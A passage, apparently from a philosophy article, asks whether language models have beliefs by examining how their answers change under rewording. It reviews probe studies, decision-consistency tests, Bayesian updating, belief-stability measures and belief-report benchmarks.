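| Information conveyed by the wording | "Is Lyon bigger than Marseille?" / "Lyon is bigger than Marseille, isn't it?" | The model may be responding to what the user seems to think. Its answer is then a poor guide to any belief about the cities. |
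| Format alone | "Does the shop open at nine?" / the same words in capitals | The answer depended on something irrelevant. If this happens often, it is strong evidence against a belief. |

We can often find out which cause is responsible by asking another question. If the model answers that Orwell is a writer and Blair isn't, we can ask whether they are the same man. If it answers that they are, ignorance of the identity can't explain its answers, just as it wouldn't explain the same answers from Ben. If the model changes its answer about Ann, Bob and Cy, we can take it through the proof in small steps and ask again.

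The easiest cause to overlook is probably that different wordings can convey different information. A user who writes "I believe that Lyon is bigger than Marseille" instead of "Lyon is bigger than Marseille" has added a fact about herself, and may want a different reply. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) reports that when a user states a belief based on a false claim, models often check the claim and fail to acknowledge the belief. That may be a poor way to treat the user, but it gives little evidence about whether the model has a belief about the claim.

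A change of format is the most damaging, since capital letters give no believer a reason to change her mind about a shop. But we still have to rule out a problem with reading. Models have had difficulty counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", and Grzankowski and colleagues explain that a model may receive the word as three chunks, "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as ten letters. They consider this more like a limitation of perception than of thought. Capital letters can alter the chunks too, so a model may misread them as a person misreads bad handwriting. But that would excuse only the occasional mistake, and a model that handles text in capitals well on other occasions must have been able to read the question.

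The remaining cases are plain rewordings such as "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup". The sentences are about the same things, neither hints at an answer, and a model that uses "left" and "right" correctly elsewhere doesn't need a proof to get from one to the other. If its answer regularly changes between sentences like these, none of the first four causes can explain the change, and we should treat it much like a change caused by format.

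### People fail too

People who think language models have beliefs often reply that humans are inconsistent too. Smolin and Wilder point out that people's numerical statements and choices violate the laws of probability and depend on how we ask the question. They ask whether a model lacks coherent beliefs if it gives an event a probability of 60% but rejects a bet on it at 2:1 odds. Many people would do the same, and we would hardly say they had no opinion about the event.

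This shows that belief doesn't require perfect consistency, but it doesn't show that models are consistent enough to have beliefs. We ascribe beliefs to people because they look for their keys where they left them, take an umbrella when they expect rain and are surprised when they turn out to be wrong. We don't rely on their getting surveys right, so we can treat a framing effect as a lapse. Herrmann and Levinstein think we have much less behaviour to go on with a language model, which acts almost entirely by producing text, so the same lapse could remove a larger share of our evidence. This contrast is weaker when a model can also operate a computer and work on a task for hours. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein think the crucial question is whether a model's outputs are stable enough for us to explain them by its goals, and their conclusion is tentative.

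Similar mistakes can also have different causes. Models learn from text written by people, so a model might reproduce a human bias because the text contains it, whether or not the model reasons as people do. Grzankowski and colleagues present the resemblance to the Moses illusion only as suggestive evidence. The resemblance does refute the claim that a being with beliefs could never make such a mistake, but it can't show that a model which makes the mistake has beliefs.

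### Could a model have guises?

Another reply is that the model, like Pierre, accepts a content under one guise and rejects it under another. We should draw this conclusion about a model, as about a person, only if there is evidence that the guises recur and connect several beliefs.

A model could in principle meet this standard. Suppose it correctly answers twenty questions about an author's books when we ask about "Orwell", and twenty about a shopkeeper's prices when we ask about "Blair". Suppose also that it can combine two facts it learned under "Orwell", but can't combine a fact it learned under "Orwell" with one it learned under "Blair" until we tell it that they are the same man. We would then have good reason to say that it has two guises for him. If we ask each question in a separate conversation, the guises must be part of what the model learned in training, since it remembers nothing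 from one conversation to the next.

A model that answers a question differently when the question is in capitals provides no such evidence, and neither did the man with the shop sign. So the reply may work for names, but it is unlikely to help with a change of format.

### Perhaps the question measured the belief badly

We could also blame the measurement. If a bathroom scale gives a different weight each time you step on it, you conclude that the scale is faulty, not that you have no weight. Similarly, when probes gave different results after researchers added negations to their sentences, Herrmann and Levinstein counted this as a failure of the measuring technique. In *Still no lie detector for language models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2025) argue that existing methods of measuring a model's beliefs fail to generalise, and that the arguments that models can't have beliefs are misguided.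 *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, a draft paper, also finds methods that read beliefs from a model's internal states too fragile, but concludes that researchers should ground them in behaviour.

Behavioural measures have their own problem with wording, as we can see from the way Hofweber and colleagues define a model's credence. They ask the model "Is it the case that *p*?" and compare the probability that it will assent with the probability that it will dissent:

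cr(*p*) = P(assent) / [P(assent) + P(dissent)]

If the model has a probability of 0.6 of saying "yes" or something to that effect, 0.2 of saying "no", and 0.2 of avoiding the question, the definition gives it a credence in *p* of 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. This is meant to be a credence in a proposition, but the question has to contain a sentence. "Is it the case that Orwell is a writer?" and "Is it the case that Blair is a writer?" may produce different numbers, and if the two sentences express one proposition, the definition gives the model two credences in it. The definition also relies on a single form of question. "Would you say that *p*?" might produce another number, and the concept of belief doesn't determine which form is right.

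It seems better not to identify a belief with the answer to any one question. Smolin and Wilder treat each answer as a noisy sign of a single underlying degree of belief and ask how well that degree predicts answers to other questions. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise measures models against a standard of coherence, and treats departures from it as something to study rather than a reason to stop talking about beliefs.

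Like the appeal to guises, this diagnosis needs a limit. You can blame the scale because other scales agree about your weight and your clothes still fit. If every way of asking a model about *p* gave a different result, and no result helped us predict any other, we would have no reason to think the model had a belief about whether *p*.

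## What tests of rewording show about language models

In experiments first reported in 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann tried to read beliefs from the internal states of Meta's LLaMA 30b model and ran into the problem of faulty measurement.

### Probes and the word "not"

Researchers gave a language model short statements such as "Scandium has the atomic number of 21" and "Rome is the name of a country", and trained probes to tell the true ones from the false ones. To check that a probe hadn't just learned something about chemistry or cities, they tested it on a subject left out of its training. On a set of common scientific facts, the best probes were right 81–83% of the time.

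They then negated some of the facts, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes' accuracy fell to 37–41%, which is worse than guessing, since about half of the new sentences were true. They trained more probes on data that included the original facts and 550 negated sentences about companies, but these were right about the negated facts only 53–60% of the time.

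A sentence and its negation aren't equivalent, so this is a test of coherence more than of rewording. If adding "doesn't" had left the probes' outputs unchanged, they would have been wrong about a negated fact whenever they were right about the original, scoring about 18%. If they had tracked truth as well as before, they would have scored about 82%. Their actual scores matched neither figure, so it is hard to say what they were tracking.

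The fault may lie with the probes, because a probe learns only to match the labels in its training examples. If none of those examples contains "not", being true and being true without containing a negation match the labels equally well. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to a program that learns to recognise cows from pictures of cows on grass, and then calls a cow on sand a camel. They also imagine a man who forecasts share prices by predicting the opposite of whatever his uncle says, because his uncle is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but they aren't what the uncle believes. Similarly, even an accurate probe might not be measuring the model's beliefs.

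Another method, which uses no labels, pairs each statement with its negation and looks for a probe whose two outputs add up to 1 without both being near 0.5. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried this, the probes met the condition almost perfectly but were right only 50–57% of the time. The probes had learned to detect the word "not", and in the model's last layer their outputs averaged 0.968 for sentences without a negation and 0.035 for sentences with one. A probe's readings can therefore be coherent without having anything to do with truth, and the probe itself can also be the reason they are incoherent.

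### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder work from a model's answers instead. In their study, from September 2026, they gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains:

- **Kidney disease.** The model receives a patient's profile from a United States health survey. The unknown is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease.
- **Werewolf.** In this game, players with secret roles try to work out who the werewolves are. The model receives a transcript, and the unknown is whether a particular player is a werewolf.
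- **Survey experiments.** The model receives a description of two experimental conditions. The unknown is whether the average outcome was higher in the first.

Each case has 16 outputs. Three are reports of how likely the unknown is: a numerical probability, a choice from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and a choice among five ranges. The other 13 are yes-or-no decisions. One is a simple decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The remaining 12 form four triplets, and the three decisions in a triplet are equivalent for anyone who cares only about the expected result.

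Here is one triplet for the kidney patient, where *z* is the degree of belief that the patient has the disease.

| Version | What the prompt specifies | When the answer should be yes |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Screen if the probability of disease is at least 33.3% | *z* ≥ 1/3 |
| Bet | Gain 2 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 point if not | 2*z* − (1 − *z*) > 0, so *z* > 1/3 |
| Error costs | Missing a sick patient costs twice as much as screening a healthy one | 2*z* > 1 − *z*, so *z* > 1/3 |

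Someone with a credence of 0.4 should answer yes to all three, and someone with 0.25 should answer no to all three. The other triplets work the same way, with odds of 4:1, 9:1 and 19:1 and thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%.

Smolin and Wilder then ask whether a single number for each case, the same *z* throughout, can predict all 16 outputs. They treat the model's numerical report as a noisy reading whose average is *z*. For each kind of decision they use the equation

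logit Pr(yes) = α + β · logit(*z*), with β > 0

where logit(*p*) is the logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*). The number β says how sharply the decision depends on the degree of belief, and α shifts the point at which the answer changes. Yes and no are equally likely when logit(*z*) = −α/β. If a model follows the instructions in our triplet exactly, that point is *z* = 1/3 in all three versions.

Suppose β is 4. A model with the right threshold will then answer yes 76% of the time when *z* is 0.4 and 16% of the time when *z* is 0.25. Now suppose the model has the right threshold for the error-cost version but a threshold of 1/2 for the bet. When *z* is 0.4, it will usually screen the patient and usually decline the bet. This is a framing effect, but both answers come from the same degree of belief. The equation therefore distinguishes two failures that a count of changed answers would not. A model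 may apply different thresholds to one degree of belief, or there may be no degree of belief that predicts what it does.

Smolin and Wilder fitted the equation on some cases and tested it on others. In the new cases, they worked out *z* from the three likelihood reports alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then worked out *z* from the decisions and predicted the reports. They measured how often the predictions put a pair of outputs in the right order, where guessing would score 0.5. The predictions scored 0.8–0.95 for highly capable models and accounted for 60–90% of the variation in their outputs. They scored much lower for weaker models.

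Predictions for the best models also remained accurate when the fitting left out one version of the decision, one of the three domains, or both. Letting each case have two hidden numbers, or the answers depend on *z* in a more complicated way, made no detectable difference. For the best models, the numerical report alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the answers combined, so asking a model for a probability seems to be a good way to measure its *z* in these settings.

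Smolin and Wilder examined the thresholds of three models in detail. The weaker ones, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B, showed framing effects, and models often needed a higher *z* to accept a bet than to make the matching decision. These effects were largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model. Even the weaker models' decisions varied systematically with *z*, and Smolin and Wilder think it is useful to say that these models have degrees of belief, though perhaps not in the form of probabilities. Smolin and Wilder don't call the framing effects irrational, since a model reluctant to bet might just be risk-averse.

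This is good evidence against the claim that models' answers are too disorderly for talk of belief to explain anything. It is weaker evidence about rewording, because the prompts hardly vary the words for what the model is supposed to believe. All 16 are about a patient with "chronic kidney disease". The task changes instead, and the three tasks in a triplet are equivalent only if the model is indifferent to risk, which takes a line of algebra to see. A model could pass every test in the study and still give a different probability if the prompt used "chronic renal disease".

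The notion of belief is also purely predictive. A hospital's risk calculator, which turns a patient's age and blood pressure into a probability and compares it with a threshold, would fit the equation perfectly. Few of us would say the calculator believes the patient is ill. The models also played Werewolf, which the calculator can't do, and that breadth makes the case for belief stronger. But Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

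The tests covered only single decisions in which every unknown had two possible values. The newest models tested belong to the GPT-5.6 series, so the results may not hold for later ones. Smolin and Wilder also dropped any case in which they couldn't read all 16 outputs. This removed 37% of Llama 3.1 70B's Werewolf cases, so the figures for that model cover only the cases in which it kept to the required format.

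### Asking the same question twice

Before we blame a changed answer on the wording, we need to know how often the answer changes when the wording stays the same. Smolin and Wilder tested this on 30 cases from each domain. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five separate pieces of reasoning about each case, and asked for a probability five times after each piece. About half the variation in a model's answers to a single case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning it had written.

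A model can reach different degrees of belief about the same patient from exactly the same prompt. Researchers who ask each wording only once may mistake this variation for sensitivity to wording. If a model contradicts itself in 12% of pairs when we reword the question and in 10% when we repeat it word for word, the 12% is weak evidence that the model is sensitive to wording.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, use a test that comes closer to Anna's two credences. They start from forecasting questions, such as whether a new Spider-Man film will get 95% or higher on the review site Rotten Tomatoes, and ask a model for the probabilities of several related events. They check whether the answers break one of three rules:

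- **Extensionality.** Two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability. "The film scores at least 95%" and "The film doesn't score below 95%" would be such a pair.
- **Normalisation.** The probabilities of all the alternatives should add up to 1.
- **Monotonicity.** An event can't be more probable than another event that it guarantees.

Whenever a model breaks one of these rules, a bookmaker can construct a Dutch book, a set of bets on which the model is sure to lose money. If the model assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, the bookmaker can sell it bets on both for a total of $1.10 and will pay back exactly $1. The pair about the film is obviously equivalent, so Anna's excuse wouldn't apply to the model.

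Filbry and colleagues ask each question in its own chat, and then ask all of them in a single chat. These settings test different requirements. In a single chat, the model's earlier answer is in its context, so it may give equal probabilities only by copying a number. But inconsistency is also hardest to excuse there, because we can most clearly demand equal credences from someone who is considering both sentences. Separate chats test whether the model reaches the same number from either description alone. A person can fail that test through inattention, as the physicians may have done, and correct herself as soon as she sees both descriptions.

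### Failing to update by the rules

Other results from 2026 look much worse for models. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) studies how models revise their probabilities when they receive evidence. It measures the "information processing gap", or how far a revision departs from the Bayesian rule. According to Filbry and colleagues, the comparison relies on the initial probability the model states for each of four fixed hypotheses and the probability it states for the evidence if that hypothesis were true.

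A simpler case has two hypotheses. A model gives each a probability of 0.5, and gives the evidence a probability of 0.8 if the first is true and 0.2 if the second is true. By Bayes' rule, its new probability for the first should be 0.8. If it reports 0.65, its answer is inconsistent with the probabilities it gave.

Chen and colleagues tried several ways of getting a model to take account of evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian revisions, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rule of thumb often led to better performance on later tasks than exact Bayesian calculation. They conclude that the models' probabilistic pictures of the world are inaccurate. If a model's estimates of the probability of the evidence are poor, an exact calculation will carry the error into the result, while a cruder method may avoid some of it.

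A model's probability is supposed to change when it sees evidence, so these failures don't support the claim that models respond differently to equivalent wordings. They do suggest that models fall short of a strict version of the coherence requirement. But Khurram Yamin and colleagues point out in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) that an agent's stated beliefs can truthfully explain its decisions without being fully consistent as probabilities. Smolin and Wilder test whether beliefs fit decisions, and Chen and colleagues test whether beliefs fit the rule for learning. A model can pass one test and fail the other, as people often do.

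Performance also depends on where the numbers come from. Filbry and colleagues found that models generally violated the Bayesian rule when they couldn't reason at length before answering. Modern reasoning models, however, calculated the correct result when the researchers supplied the starting probabilities and the facts about how the evidence arose. This shows skill at a kind of exercise, but a statistics student can get full marks in such exercises and still overreact to surprising news when nobody supplies the numbers. Larger models seem to be more consistent in general. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) cites earlier studies in which they broke laws of logic and probability less often than smaller ones.

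### Whether a belief survives among others

Two equally strong beliefs can differ in how secure they are. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Samantha Dies and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns similar support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but also treats "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible. Its belief about Oslo is more fragile, but we couldn't tell this from the probabilities of the first two statements alone.

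Their measure uses a probe that sorts statements into true, false and neither. They count a statement as a belief if the probe puts it in the first group, and as something the model doesn't disbelieve if the probe puts it in the first or the third. To find the stability of a belief *P*, they take each other statement *x* that the model doesn't disbelieve, give the model the sentence "Given *x*, *P*", and probe again:

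stability of *P* = (number of *x* for which Pr(*P* given *x*) > *t*) / (number of all such *x*)

Here *t* is the lowest probability of truth that the probe gave to any of the model's beliefs. If there are 100 other statements that the model doesn't disbelieve, and the probability of *P* stays above *t* given 88 of them, the stability of *P* is 0.88.

That was also the typical figure for statements about the locations of cities across the 12 models. Medical statements averaged 0.71 and definitions of words 0.74. The strength of a belief accounted for less than half of the variation in its stability. Dies and colleagues then challenged the models repeatedly in conversation. Among beliefs of equal strength, the less stable ones changed more in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and domain.

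This link with behaviour partly answers the worry about the uncle. If a probe's readings help to predict which answers a model will abandon, they probably reflect something the model uses. The readings were also nearly coherent, although exact coherence was uncommon. The researchers typically had to adjust the probabilities for a pair of statements and the matching conditional by only 0.015 to 0.062 to make them obey the laws of a three-valued probability theory. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes did far worse with negation, so how orderly a model seems may depend heavily on the probe.

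Stability is still not the same as indifference to wording, because "given *x*" adds new content, and learning it should sometimes change a rational believer's mind. Someone who supposes that Oslo is in Sweden should stop believing, under that supposition, that it is in Norway. The fault in the example is that the model hasn't ruled out Sweden. The threshold *t* is also undemanding. The probe divides its probability among three groups, so *t* can be as low as about a third, and a belief that "survives" may be no more probable than its rivals combined.

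### Two names and two languages

None of these studies swaps two names for one person or asks the same question in two languages, so none tests cases like Orwell's or that of Kripke's Pierre. Swapping "Orwell" for "Blair" would test whether a model has connected two names that reasoning alone could not connect. If a study instead replaced an English sentence with its French translation, it would test something close to an obvious equivalence, at least for a model that can translate between them when asked.

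Like Pierre, a model could give conflicting answers in two languages, because its French and English training texts may contain different claims. But Pierre doesn't know that Londres is London. If a model translates "Londres" correctly and still gives conflicting answers about the city in French and English, it has the information Pierre lacks but isn't using it. It would then be like Elga and Rayo's Jack, whose information about his neighbour is available for one question but not for another.

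We could find out by asking the model both questions in one conversation, and also asking whether they are about the same city. If its answers then stopped conflicting, we should say that the model had the information but could retrieve it only from some prompts. If they still conflicted after the model had confirmed that the city was the same, the conflict would be harder to reconcile with a belief about the city.

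### When the user reports a belief

Researchers have also tested how well models understand sentences about what somebody believes. The results don't show whether the models themselves have beliefs, since a model could answer every question correctly without having any, or get many wrong despite having firm ones.

In one task from KaBLE, a benchmark introduced by Suzgun and colleagues in 2025, a model is given a sentence of the form "I believe that X" and then asked, "Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is always "yes", because the user has just said so, but models answered "no" more often when X was false than when it was true.

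Quang Minh Nguyen and Luis Frentzen Salim repeated the task in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*. They tested ten models with 18 ways of expressing a belief, using 500 true statements and 500 false ones. With "believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points higher for true statements than for false ones. The gap was 49 points with "am certain" and 50 with "vaguely remember". With "seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points higher for false statements.

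The reversal may occur because models first check whether the statement is true. A model that does this will tend to reject both a belief in something false and a doubt about something true. In a sample of the models' written reasoning, 43% of the passages consisted mainly of checking the statement. When the statement was false, only 25% of these passages led to the right answer, compared with 76% of the others. To test whether checking caused the errors, Nguyen and Salim added an instruction that either required or forbade it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the statement was false.

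| Expression | No instruction | Checking required | Checking forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| "believe", "think", "suppose", "am certain" | 48.3 | 37.2 | 80.7 |
| "vaguely remember" | 33.4 | 25.0 | 62.0 |
| "am 80% confident" | 57.0 | 36.0 | 81.5 |
| "seriously doubt" | 69.1 | 61.2 | 80.6 |

The models had been answering whether X was true instead of whether the user believed it. A single instruction removed much of this failure, so they were mostly able to do the task. They had treated "I believe that …" as extensional, so that the truth of the report depended on the truth of the sentence inside it. This is a more basic mistake than missing the difference between "Orwell" and "Blair".

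The benchmark's answer key is doubtful for the verb "remember". We don't normally say that a person remembers something that never happened, only that she seems to remember it. If a user says she vaguely remembers that X, and X is false, "no" is a defensible answer to "Do I vaguely remember that X?" This may explain part of the largest gap, but not the gap for "am certain", since people can be certain of falsehoods. The researchers tested only models whose internal workings are public, ten in all, and didn't test longer conversations.

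Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, tested whether a false statement in the prompt changes what a model says about the world. They expressed the same false claims, such as that London is the capital of France, in 19 ways and tested 18 models. They counted a model as persuaded only if it both affirmed the false claim and denied the true one. "My brother believes the capital of France is London" was one of the least persuasive forms. Commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" and sentences in the tone adults use with small children were among the most persuasive.

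Models should be sensitive to some of these differences. The sentence about the brother has a different content from the plain assertion, and can be true when London is not the capital of France. If we counted every difference among the 19 forms as wording sensitivity, we would be criticising models for a distinction that any competent reader draws. But the childish tone should not affect a model's answer, because talking to someone as if she were five gives her no further evidence about France.

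Neither study replaces a name inside a belief report with another name for the same person. Suppose we told a model that Anna believes that Orwell is a writer, but that she has never heard that Orwell is Blair, and then asked whether she believes that Blair is a writer. We couldn't mark its answer right or wrong, because Frege would say no, Salmon would say yes, and Kripke thought that something was wrong with the practice of reporting beliefs, which the question relies on.
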